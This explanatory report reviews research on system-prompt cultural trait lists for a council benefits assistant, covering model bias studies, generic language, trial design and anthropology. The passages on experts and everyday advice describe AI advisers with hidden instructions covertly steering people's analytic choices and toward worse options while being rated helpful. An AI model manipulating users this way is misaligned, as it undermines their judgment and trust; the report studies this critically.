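Neumann and colleagues found that group information biases models more in the system prompt than in the user's message. They tested six commercial models released in 2024, using 50 identities drawn mostly from categories that EU data protection law treats as sensitive, such as religion, ethnicity, political opinion and health. In each trial, they told a model that it was talking to a member of one group and asked for 200 words about the same or another group. They tested every pairing of reader and subject, so each model wrote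 2,500 descriptions for each placement of the reader's identity.

A classifier scored how negative each description was. The measure of bias is how much the description of a group changes with the reader:

range for a group = most negative score for any reader − least negative score for any reader

bias = average range over the 50 groups

If a text about centrists scores 0.7 for a socialist reader, 0.1 for a centrist reader, and somewhere in between for every other reader, the range is 0.6. The table shows the bias with the identity in the system prompt minus the bias with it in the user's message.

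| Model | Difference in bias |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |

The difference was greater in the larger model from each company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and that they lack courage and conviction when it identified the user as a nationalist. When the users stated these identities in their own messages instead, the model described centrists neutrally to both.

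However, the two placements also differed in wording. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" and named the identity. The 0.335 therefore measures the effect of position and instruction together. A model that criticises centrists on a socialist's behalf may be following the extra instruction, and larger models may show a bigger difference because they follow it better. Some replies, especially from the smaller models, misapplied it and claimed the identity for themselves ("As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand..."). To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have needed to use the same sentence in both places. The comparison still matters to a council, since a deployer who describes the public presumably wants the model to act on the description.

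A second set of prompts replaced the identity with traits, giving something the person likes, something they often do and something they value. GPT-4o proposed these traits, and the researchers had it replace any they found harmful or too biased. The White user follows darts and Formula 1 and values individualism, while the Middle Eastern user likes oud music and values hospitality. With traits instead of labels, the difference between placements fell to 0.166 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.109 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It almost disappeared in Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.042), but rose to 0.068 in GPT-4o mini.

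### Ranking applicants

Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank cases for scarce resources in 40 scenarios, including welfare benefits, housing vouchers and organ transplants. Each scenario had four cases, each with a stronger claim on a different attribute. One housing applicant had waited longer than the others, for example, while another lived in worse conditions. The user's identity had no bearing on the applicants, so a consistent model would give every user the same ranking. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which without ties is:

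τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent cases in a ranking gives a rank correlation of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Gemini 1.5 Pro made this swap in the transplant scenario. When the user's message said that the user was Black, the model ranked a patient with an excellent donor match second and a patient who had waited a long time third. When the system prompt gave the user's identity instead, the model reversed the two and explained its reasons in an imitation of Black American speech.

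In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the default than an identity in the user's message did. Traits moved them further than identities did in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result for traits may be the most important in the study for a council, because descriptions of habits and values changed the rankings without naming any group. The study does not show that a group lost resources, because the scenarios have no correct ranking and the identity belonged to the person asking, not to an applicant.

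The researchers also did not test an irrelevant addition to the prompt, which might have changed the results in close cases too. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) suggests that part of the effect of giving a model an identity has little to do with which identity it is. Models discussed questions with each other, and only the identity in one model's system prompt varied. Giving that model any identity generally made it less willing to switch to the other's answer, but the increase was larger for Black, older and female identities than for White, young and male ones.

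*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) analysed 14.8 million requests for advice and found that different cues to the same group changed the advice in only partly overlapping ways. This is another reason for officials to repeat their tests when they reword a line of the system prompt.

Deployers can also test a whole prompt by removing it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) did this with image generators that use a language model to process requests. Without the default system prompt, text decoded from the model's internal representation of a request contained far fewer words associated with demographic bias. The representation stayed about as close to the original request as it was with the prompt.

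### A list of one person's norms

In a more recent experiment, *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) put actual norms into the system prompt. The 95 norms came from Mosaica, a reference service whose cultural health profiles draw on interviews with the communities concerned, and covered Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture. Some closely resemble the council's line about refusals. According to the Nepali list, a person may hesitate to refuse directly and may say "yes" to show that they are listening rather than that they agree.

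The researchers did not assume that everyone follows these norms. They linked each norm to one or more values, then decided at random whether an invented person held each value (+1) or not (−1):

position on a norm = average of the person's scores on the linked values

A persona follows a norm if its average is positive, rejects it if the average is negative, and is neutral if the average is zero. The Nepali norm about refusals depends on two values, harmony and respect for hierarchy. A persona with both values avoids a direct "no", one with neither rejects the norm, and one with only one of them is neutral. There were ten personas per culture, 60 in all.

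Each persona had a history of 18 conversations with an assistant, which GPT-5.2 wrote to reveal the person's habits without stating their culture. The researchers then asked five models 52 real questions from health forums on behalf of each persona. For each norm the persona followed or rejected, GPT-5.2 recommended how a reply should take it into account, then judged whether the reply did so.

The table compares three conditions, in which the model saw the health question alone, the question with the earlier conversations, or a system prompt that listed the norms and the persona's position on each. The first three columns of figures show how often replies accommodated norms that the persona followed, and the last three show how often they respected the persona's rejection of a norm.

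| Model | Followed, question only | Followed, history | Followed, list | Rejected, question only | Rejected, history | Rejected, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 26.7% | 38.2% | 45.3% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 23.7% | 38.2% | 46.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 14.5% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 25.5% |

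The fifth model, Qwen3.5-397B, often produced long reasoning but no answer, including in half of the cases with added context. Its score of 0.9% on both measures with the list is therefore weak evidence of how it handles culture.

The list helped a great deal with followed norms, but the conversations helped only slightly. The models rarely inferred from a person's habits how to adapt their advice. Even in the best case with the list, replies failed to accommodate almost three-quarters of the followed norms.

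Rates for rejected norms look much better, but GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% even when it was given only the question and no information about the user. A standard reply doesn't schedule medicine around a fast or suggest consulting the family elders, so it already suits someone who rejects those customs. Compared with this question-only baseline, the list raised the rate by 3.6 points in GPT-5.2 and 1.2 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 10.5 points in DeepSeek-R1 and 14.2 in Llama, even though it correctly stated which norms the user rejected. Perhaps mentioning a norm leads a model to write about it, even when the prompt says that the person rejects it, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

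Their main score obscures the loss because it is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which rises steeply when a very low rate improves:

score = 2 × followed × rejected ÷ (followed + rejected)

DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.255 with the list, more than three times its score of 0.080 with the conversations. But it still handled about 25% of all followed and rejected norms correctly, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

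All these percentages are rough. Two people who checked 50 replies agreed with each other 74% of the time, but the automated judge agreed with one of them only 64% of the time and with the other 62%. Two judges who each approved 30% of the items at random would agree 58% of the time. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and the recommendations, and it judged its own replies as well as the other models'. The method description names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the models, but the results are for DeepSeek-R1.

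The personas are another limitation, because real values tend to go together and to vary with age, religion and schooling, whereas each persona's values were set independently, in effect by coin toss. No patients judged whether the replies were useful. Accommodating a norm can also be bad medical practice. For example, the Chinese list includes stopping prescribed medication once symptoms subside, which a good reply should anticipate and warn against.

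### When the same list goes to everyone

Each list in this experiment described one person and was correct by construction, whereas a trait list for a whole group is wrong about some of its members. The average Nepali persona followed 3.6 of the 13 norms, rejected 4.8 and was neutral about 4.6, so a prompt that stated all 13 as facts about Nepalis would have misdescribed most of the persona's positions. Random assignment probably exaggerates this, since real Nepalis presumably follow Nepali norms more often than chance, but some people in any group don't follow its norms. According to the Afghan list, for example, a person may leave medical decisions to a husband or father. An assistant that suggests bringing him along could serve a woman badly if she wants to decide about contraception alone.

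Varadarajan and colleagues did not test a list that was wrong about the user, but their results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. The correct list raised GPT-5.2's accommodation of followed norms from 3.5% to 22.2%. If the model acts on a false statement as readily as on a true one, a statement would change about 19 replies in 100, whether or not the person wanted the change. In the town of 1,000 where 700 people hedge their refusals, about 131 residents would benefit and 56 would get an accommodation that doesn't suit them. Among the 150 members of the minority, about 8 would benefit and 20 would get an unsuitable accommodation. The real numbers could be very different, partly because health norms differ from norms about refusing an appointment and because a resident can object.

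Whether a user's objection to a cultural norm helps probably depends on the model. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) gave six models scenes in which a local norm conflicts with someone's preference, and had them choose between the two. In one scene, the norm at an Indian dinner is to wait for the host, but a guest would rather start while the food is hot. Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini were the most willing to allow the preference. Models were more accepting of preferences based on identity or health than of those based on habit or convenience.

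Nobody could argue with the model's choice, because the scenes were not conversations. Borah and colleagues also presented the scenes to people in five countries, who disagreed most about situations set in their own culture, perhaps because they knew how often people there break the rules as well as the rules themselves. The models could often match the majority's choice, but they were poor at identifying where people disagreed (the best correlation was 0.24).

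### Facts about a place

A council could avoid these problems by limiting its prompt to facts, though cultural facts can have side effects too. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) added text from a web search to a small Gemini model's prompt. Accuracy on everyday questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. In another test, the model had to guess a person's nationality from a trait such as being "a fighter", and the only correct response was to say that it was unsure. With the search results, the model chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. Ninety raters, nine from each of ten national cultures, found its stories no more culturally informed with the search results than without them. The added text changed with every question, so a short, fixed set of facts that officials have checked might do better.

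A system prompt can also make answers more specific without supplying any facts. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese. They ran each topic under three conditions: no added system prompt, a prompt asking for a direct and concise answer, and a prompt demanding a single best response. None of the topics or prompts named a country. A bilingual coder read all 2,520 answers and recorded whose rules each one assumed. A second coder agreed on 83% of a sample of 150.

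The language of the question had a strong effect. Without an added prompt, the American companies' models assumed Chinese rules in 42.9% of their answers to questions in Chinese and 0.4% of their answers to questions in English. All seven models showed the same tendency. Adding a prompt that demanded a single response raised the share of answers that committed to one country from 37% to 76% in the American models and from 44% to 72% in the Chinese ones. With that prompt, 74.5% of all answers to questions in English assumed American rules, and 53.3% of answers to questions in Chinese assumed Chinese rules.

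Wang and Suresh could not score these answers as right or wrong, because no specific person had asked the questions. But the instruction contained no information that could have made the choice of country more accurate. Someone in Germany who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance would be better off with a general answer, or a question about where she lives, than with a confident account of the Chinese system. Questions from real residents would probably contain more clues about where they live than a bare topic does.

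This is a good argument for the council's line about housing claims, because the council knows for certain which municipality it is, and the answer is the same for almost everyone who uses the service. The council doesn't know for certain how residents refuse an appointment, and the way they do it varies more from person to person.

### The missing experiment

The weaknesses of these experiments suggest how to design the randomised trial outlined earlier, which would compare the benefits assistant with and without its trait list.

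Researchers would first need to know which residents the line about refusals fits, and they should judge this by behaviour, not by surname or community. They could ask each resident to decline several offers in writing, then have coders who know nothing about the residents classify the replies as direct or hedged. This would measure how well the line fits each person. Zhong and colleagues had such a measure for values, but nobody has had one for how users phrase a refusal.

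A few weeks later, the same residents would arrange practice appointments through the assistant. Each would get a private instruction, such as "you can come on Tuesday, but only if you find a babysitter" or "you cannot come on Tuesday", and would answer the assistant's offer in their own words. The researchers would know from the instruction what each resident meant, so they could check whether the assistant was right to keep the slot, release it or ask a question. They would not need a second model as judge, and no claimant would lose a real appointment.

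The trial should randomly assign each resident to one of three prompts:

- **Facts only:** the lines on dates and housing claims.
- **Trait list:** the same facts, plus the lines on consensus and refusals.
- **Neutral text:** the same facts, plus two lines of similar length about something irrelevant, such as the history of the town hall.

Comparing the trait list with the neutral text would separate the effect of the description from the effect of adding any text. The researchers should also word each line in several ways and test at least two models, because results have varied so much with wording and model.

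The main result would be the change in the assistant's error rate, calculated separately for residents who fit the list and those who don't, because the overall rate can fall even when the rate for plain speakers rises.

The size of the trial depends on the smaller group. For an 80% chance of detecting a change between two error rates, *p* and *q*, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed with each prompt is roughly:

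*n* = 7.84 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 20% requires about 200 plain speakers per prompt. If plain speakers make up 30% of residents, the researchers would have to recruit about 650 people per prompt, or nearly 2,000 in total, unless they deliberately recruited more plain speakers. Comparing the effects on the two groups precisely would require more people.

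The researchers can measure how easily residents can correct a mistake by counting the messages it takes to get the slot back and checking whether the assistant repeats the mistake at the next appointment. If the practice results are good enough to justify a live trial, a staff member should confirm every cancellation before the slot goes to somebody else.

A trial in one town may still be too small to show how the prompts affect its minority. The invented town has 105 plain speakers in the minority community, so even if all of them took part, each of the three prompts would be tested on only 35. Several towns would have to run the same trial and pool their results, which would require sharing their prompts with each other.

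## Experiments on people: what generalisations about groups do to those who read them

A trait list could make an assistant misread residents without changing anyone's beliefs about the town. It entrenches a stereotype only if people who read the list, or who act on the assistant's advice, believe the stereotype more firmly as a result. Nobody appears to have tested this with a public chatbot. But psychologists have studied what people infer from generic sentences, and recent experiments have measured how closely people follow an AI adviser with hidden instructions.

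### Weak evidence, strong conclusions

In 2010 Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman ran four experiments with invented animals, about which participants could have no existing beliefs. In one task, people read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated how many lorches had them. In another, they read a percentage and judged whether the sentence was true. People took the sentence to cover nearly all lorches, yet often accepted it as true when only 10% or 30% had purple feathers. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) describe such generic sentences as having strong implications but needing little evidence to be accepted.

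In *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same asymmetry holds for sentences about people, since it could help explain how unfounded stereotypes spread. They found it for invented social groups, at about the same strength as for animals.

An official could accept the council's line "People here avoid saying no directly" because many residents do, and a colleague who reads it later could conclude that nearly everyone does.

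How much harm this does depends on how weak the original evidence was. Suppose the assistant offers 1,000 appointments and residents refuse 300 of them. Another 150 residents can come, but only with some effort, and say "Tuesday could be difficult". Residents who hedge their refusals use the same words. The chance that the message is a refusal then depends on how many people hedge:

| Share of residents who hedge | Refusals worded this way | All messages worded this way | Chance that the message is a refusal |
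|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 240 | 38% |
| 70% | 210 | 360 | 58% |
| 95% | 285 | 435 | 66% |

A reader who assumes that 95% of residents hedge is overconfident if the true figure is 70%, but still right about which reading of a message is more likely. If the true figure is 30%, the reader will treat the message as a probable refusal when it is more likely to be an acceptance. The worst case is therefore a generalisation that one person accepted on thin evidence and another took to be true of almost everyone.

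People may accept some generic sentences on even less evidence than others. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) describes a theory that people generalise more readily about consequential traits, particularly harmful ones, because failing to avoid a danger does more harm than avoiding something harmless. This would make "newer residents cheat on their claims" easier to accept than a sentence about politeness. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) tested the idea in three preregistered experiments, reported in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*. Danger made people more willing to accept a generic sentence, but the effect was probably smaller than earlier work had suggested.

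*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific conclusions. Participants thought that generic conclusions applied more broadly than conclusions in the past tense, but found the past-tense versions more credible. So although officials may worry that a precise statement will sound weak, "In last year's survey, 70% of residents softened a refusal" would probably be more believable than the council's line, as well as less sweeping. The language models interpreted generic conclusions even more broadly than laypeople did, which is a concern if a model reads a trait list the same way. However, the study tested scientific conclusions, not descriptions of a town.

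### From a common habit to a fixed nature

Somebody can believe that nearly all residents hedge their refusals without believing that hedging is in their nature. Essentialism is the belief that such a trait is in a group's nature, and Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) tested whether generic sentences also encourage it. They showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies, who varied in race, sex and age so that readers could not match them to a familiar group. Some readers got generic text ("Zarpies are scared of ladybugs"), and others got text that described only the person in the picture ("This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs").

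Children and adults who got the generic version of the book were more likely to treat being a Zarpie as something inborn that explained how a person behaved. In a further experiment, the researchers led some parents to hold these essentialist beliefs, and those parents used more generic sentences when they talked about the book with their children. Generic language can therefore produce essentialist beliefs, which lead people to use more of it.

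Later work supports the effect on children, but researchers dispute how general it is. Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes (2021) ran a preregistered online experiment with 204 children aged four and a half to eight. Generic language again strengthened the belief that a group's traits have internal causes, and also the belief that people cannot easily change groups. Noyes and Keil (2019) argued that a generic sentence mainly marks a group as a meaningful category, and that readers supply the cause from what they already know. In their experiments, generic sentences about biological traits led people to infer that the group had an essence, while sentences about social circumstances, such as low pay, led them to other explanations.

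Noyes and Keil's account seems to fit the council's case better, because manners have several plausible causes. A reader could attribute the habit of avoiding "no" to upbringing, local etiquette or fear of losing a benefit. Residents and officials also know people in the town, whereas the Zarpies are an invented group. The line "Newer residents are blunt" is riskier, because it labels a group that some readers may already regard as different by nature. According to *What a Loaded Generalization* (2015), people learn essentialist beliefs about nationality, race or religion from others rather than being born with them, and generic sentences are an important way of passing them on.

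### Teaching people about cultural differences

Telling people about differences between real groups can make them both more accurate and more inclined to stereotype. Wolsko, Park and colleagues (2000) had White American students read one of two short texts. The first recommended appreciating the differences between ethnic groups, and the second recommended looking past them. The first text led to stronger but more accurate stereotypes than the second, and made students rely more on group membership when they judged individuals.

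The result illustrates the problem with lists of traits, although neither text was one. An official who learns that 77% of the majority and 30% of the minority hedge their refusals understands the town better, but also has a new reason to use someone's surname to guess how they speak.

Courses on culture raise the same problem. Buchtel (2014), whose title contrasts cultural sensitivity with cultural stereotyping, reported both positive and negative effects of a university class in cultural psychology. Fischer (2011) had already examined the effects of cross-cultural training on essentialist beliefs separately from its effects on cultural intelligence, the ability to deal with people from other cultures. A course evaluation that measured only whether officials felt better prepared would miss a rise in essentialism. The same applies to a trait list, which staff might like because it makes residents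 seem easier to understand.

### A physiotherapist and three simulated patients

An assistant may repeat stereotypes to someone whose job requires them to listen and be pleasant. In *How does interaction with LLM powered chatbots shape human understanding of culture?*, Dai, Zhu and Chen (2025) studied this with one participant, "Lisa" (a pseudonym), a physiotherapist at an Australian teaching hospital who had moved from China three years earlier. To practise interviewing patients, she had GPT-4o play a 45-year-old woman with neck pain, first as a Chinese patient, then as an Australian and then as an Indian. They spoke aloud, and the researchers analysed the recordings turn by turn.

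The three patients had the same medical problem but different families. The Chinese patient's parents lived with her and helped when she went for treatment. The Australian patient had a supportive partner and spent weekends gardening and having barbecues with friends. The Indian patient was a housewife who wanted to recover quickly.

Lisa did not follow up the Chinese patient's remark about her parents, although physiotherapists normally want to know about help at home. She said afterwards that the remark had struck her as a stereotype, and that she doubted whether elderly parents could provide the care this patient needed. She was much warmer with the Australian patient, and suggested ways the partner could help, such as cooking and cleaning. Yet in the interview she called the portrayal of the helpful partner a stereotype too, because she had met plenty of Australian men who were less helpful.

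Lisa was least sure about the Indian patient, a housewife. The only Indian patient she had treated in real life was a man, and she did not know whether making this one a housewife was a stereotype. Later in that conversation, Lisa herself said the patient wanted to get better because of all the housework the patient had to do.

Dai and colleagues conclude that stereotypes became entrenched in Lisa's interactional repertoire, the things she could readily say and do in a conversation. The recordings show her using the model's assumptions in her own reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence that her beliefs changed. Agreeing with a patient is ordinary professional courtesy, and a physiotherapist may think no more about it an hour later. Lisa may also have become more cooperative with practice, since every conversation took place in the same order. The study did not include a comparison with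 a patient whose background was left out of the prompt.

The pattern is still plausible. Lisa resisted where she knew the culture from the inside and accepted most where she knew it least, and an official from outside the town would be in a similar position. But longer use can also make people more critical. In a related case study, a woman called Dorothy talked to a chatbot for two weeks. She began by trying to treat it as a person and ended up criticising its cultural clichés.

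### Experts and a coin flip

Lisa could at least hear the stereotypes, whereas Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested what happens when an instruction is completely hidden. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind their experiment, that experts who delegate work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. Officials who sign letters drafted by an assistant presumably assume the same.

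*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial with 50 people experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what. Each person used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse invented data from a farming cooperative. The aim was to determine whether an advisory service had raised productivity enough for the cooperative to extend it to every farm, or whether the cooperative should close it.

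The analysis required four decisions with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to adjust for differences in levels or compare changes over time
- whether to cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to weight farms equally or by how much they produce

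A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent received this instruction in a hidden system prompt and had to argue for its side, but also to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the evidence was clearly against it, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This rate would result if the coin determined 72% of the decisions and participants chose independently in the other 28%, agreeing with the agent in half of those (72 + 14 = 86). When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

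The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, and the effect was not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If it holds up, a slant in small technical choices can determine a policy even when the adviser has little success arguing for it openly.

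When justifying their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent.

The agent also made the work better. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Given those gains, the participants' reliance on it does not seem foolish. Removing the hidden instruction would not have made the agent neutral, because without one it picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

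A trait list is a weaker instruction than the one in this experiment because it does not tell the assistant to argue for anything. An official may also know the town far better than the analysts knew farming. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task had low stakes and little to do with values, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them or the bias matches their own. A matching bias is a worry with trait lists, since an official who already thinks residents are evasive has no reason to question advice based on that belief.

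### Advice that is worse for the user

Both options in the farming task were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. A different experiment comes closer to the case of a resident who is harmed by losing an appointment. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same aim plus established persuasion techniques.

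The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that participants would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Even so, 87% of participants called one of these advisers helpful with the financial decisions and 79% called the other helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

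A council has no such aim, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a trait list would lead to bad advice. They do suggest that residents would often not notice bad advice when they received it.

### From a prompt to a later policy

Some people worry that stereotypes will become entrenched if a generalisation in the prompt shapes the assistant's replies, the replies influence a resident or official, and that person repeats the idea in a case note, a report or the next version of the prompt. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately.

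| Link | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reply | Identities and norms in a system prompt change what models write | A list describing a whole town, in a live service |
| Reply to decision | Analysts and ordinary users followed advisers with hidden instructions | Advice that rests on a cultural generalisation |
| Reply to belief about a group | Generic sentences about invented groups increased essentialism | Advice that contains no generic sentence |
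| Belief or advice to new text | Parents used more generic sentences, and analysts repeated the agent's arguments | Officials' case notes and reports |
| New text to policy or a new prompt | None found | The whole link |

The third link is weakest for residents, because someone who writes to the benefits assistant will probably never see the sentence "People here avoid saying no directly". She sees a message that her slot has gone to somebody else. Hiding the generalisation may make it less likely to change what residents believe about each other. The experiments on generic sentences therefore apply mainly to officials who write or read the prompt, unless the assistant starts giving residents explanations such as "people here usually prefer not to refuse outright".

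Retelling could then strengthen any stereotypes that do get through. Dai and colleagues cite experiments by Kashima and others in which people who passed on a story kept the details that fitted a stereotype more often than those that did not. An official summarising a hundred conversations might do the same. If every office in a region uses the same assistant, their reports could also agree simply because they share a prompt. IT之家 says the farming experiment's researchers warned about this "false consensus".

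A trait list could also lead to records that seem to confirm it, without changing anybody's beliefs. In the example where 70% of residents hedge, 210 of the 300 refusals are indirect and 90 are plain. If the assistant treats all 360 messages saying "Tuesday could be difficult" as refusals, its records will contain 450 refusals, of which 80% are indirect. An official who checks the list against these records will find stronger support for it than the true figure of 70% provides. To find the error, the council would have to ask the residents what they had meant.

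## Arguments and case records: trait lists in anthropology and public services

Hospitals and social services taught their staff lists of ethnic groups' supposed traits decades before anyone could write such traits into a system prompt. These assumptions affected patients and families, and public inquiries and courts have examined some of the results. The lists rely on an idea of culture that came from anthropology but that anthropologists have long distrusted.

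### From pocket guides to humility

"Cultural competence", the ability to work well with people from other cultures, became prominent in the United States in the 1980s. According to *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model*, people who taught it often assumed that clinicians struggled with minority patients because they lacked information, and that facts about cultural groups would solve the problem. Early definitions treated cultures as static and uniform. Jenks (2011) recalls in *From "Lists of Traits" to "Open-Mindedness"* that pocket guides listing ethnic groups alphabetically were especially common then.

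The movement grew after 1997, when Anne Fadiman published a book about Lia Lee, the daughter of Hmong immigrants in California. Lia's doctors diagnosed epilepsy and prescribed a complicated set of drugs, while her parents believed that her soul had left her and took her to a shaman. A seizure at age four left her brain-dead, and Fadiman blamed cross-cultural misunderstanding. In 1991–92, only 13 of 98 surveyed US medical schools offered a course in cultural sensitivity. Nearly ten years later, a survey in California found that every medical school covered cultural diversity in a required course.

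In 1998 the physicians Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García proposed "cultural humility" as an alternative to cultural competence. They argued that nobody finishes learning about other people's cultures, so clinicians should keep examining their own assumptions and their power over patients. MacKenzie and Hatala (2019), in *Addressing culture within healthcare settings*, also turn to humility because of the limits of competence, though Canadian medical bodies still ask for culturally competent care. The two ideas now often appear together. *Communication between Norwegian Pakistani patients and healthcare providers* (2025) calls for better cultural competence but warns that stereotypes persist when staff assume everyone in a group shares the same values.

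### How a description makes people look alike

The best-known anthropological argument against such descriptions is "Writing Against Culture", a 1991 essay by Lila Abu-Lughod, who did long-term fieldwork with a Bedouin community in Egypt. She later reviewed a Spanish translation, *Escribir contra la cultura* (Abu-Lughod, 2012). She accepts that "culture" was an improvement on "race", because people learn a culture and can change it. But she thinks anthropologists have used the word to make differences look almost as fixed as racial ones. In the original English, she calls culture "the essential tool for making other" (quoted in *Lila Abu-Lughod*, Sheedy, 2023).

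She argues that when researchers turn fieldwork into a sentence about a people, what they leave out makes the group seem to be a separate kind of people with a nature of its own, which is essentialism. The individuals they talked to disagree with one another, and leaving out the disagreements makes the group look uniform. Leaving out people's doubts and contradictions makes the group's beliefs look coherent, and leaving out changes in their circumstances makes its way of life look timeless.

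In the Bedouin community, for example, people explained an accidental death by stupidity, the evil eye, fate or the will of God, and one person might give several of these explanations. Talk of God's will was associated with men and ritual funeral laments with women, and both helped to justify the differences in power between the sexes. A line such as "Bedouins accept death as God's will" would leave out the laments and therefore much of what the women had to say.

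Abu-Lughod adds that generalisation is typically the language of people outside what they describe, including managers and administrators. A council's system prompt fits this description, since officials write it about residents who never see it.

The argument is strongest against generic sentences like the council's line about saying no, and weaker against a dated survey figure, which allows for change and for people who differ. Abu-Lughod proposes writing about particular people, such as one man and his three wives instead of "polygamy", but she wants this to complement other research. An office that serves thousands of people can't plan its work from life stories alone. Adam Kuper argues more moderately in his 1999 book *Culture: The Anthropologists' Account* that a cultural explanation can be useful in its place but is always partial, because politics, economics, institutions and biology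 also affect what people do.

### The bus driver and the exchange student

In *Anthropology in the Clinic*, Kleinman and Benson (2006) brought the argument to doctors. They object that medicine often treats culture as another word for ethnicity, nationality or language, and then assigns a core set of beliefs to "the Mexican patient". They give the example of a list that says Chinese people eat pork and Jews don't. Millions of Chinese people are Muslims or vegetarians, and one of the two writers is a Jew who loves pork.

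Even an accurate trait list may not help, because culture may not explain the case at all. In one published example, a Mexican man in California with HIV had not been regularly bringing his four-year-old son, who also had the virus, to the clinic. The clinicians assumed he had a radically different cultural understanding of the illness. An anthropologist found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He was a very poorly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and had no time for the visits.

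This is the same kind of mistake as taking "Tuesday could be difficult" for a polite refusal when a man only needs a babysitter. Even an accurate statement about how Mexicans understand illness would have drawn the clinicians' attention to the wrong thing.

Cultural knowledge did help in another case. Miss Lin, a 24-year-old student from Beijing, dropped out of treatment in the United States after a psychiatrist diagnosed mixed depression and anxiety. A cousin was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and the stigma in her family was so strong that she couldn't accept the diagnosis. She pointed out that doctors in China would speak of neurasthenia, a stress-related condition, and her clinicians reconnected with her by using that term. A doctor who already knew the term might have offered it sooner. But Kleinman and Benson warn that many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression,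 so offering "neurasthenia" to every Chinese patient would create a new stereotype.

They also admit that no robust evaluations show that systematic attention to culture improves clinical services, and they blame researchers for not measuring it. Their two cases illustrate how a cultural assumption can mislead or help, but can't establish how often either happens. They add that patients may find questions about their culture intrusive or feel singled out by them.

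### The trouble with open-mindedness

Jenks investigated how trainers had responded to such criticism. In 2005 and 2006 she attended eight workshops, training sessions and conferences in Southern California and interviewed 27 people, including trainers, medical students and patient advocates. Every session warned against assuming that members of a group are all alike. Nearly every one distinguished between a stereotype, which is assumed to be true of a particular person, and a generalisation, which is used as a starting point for questions. By this distinction, a nurse who hears that Mexicans have large families should ask a Mexican patient whether she has one.

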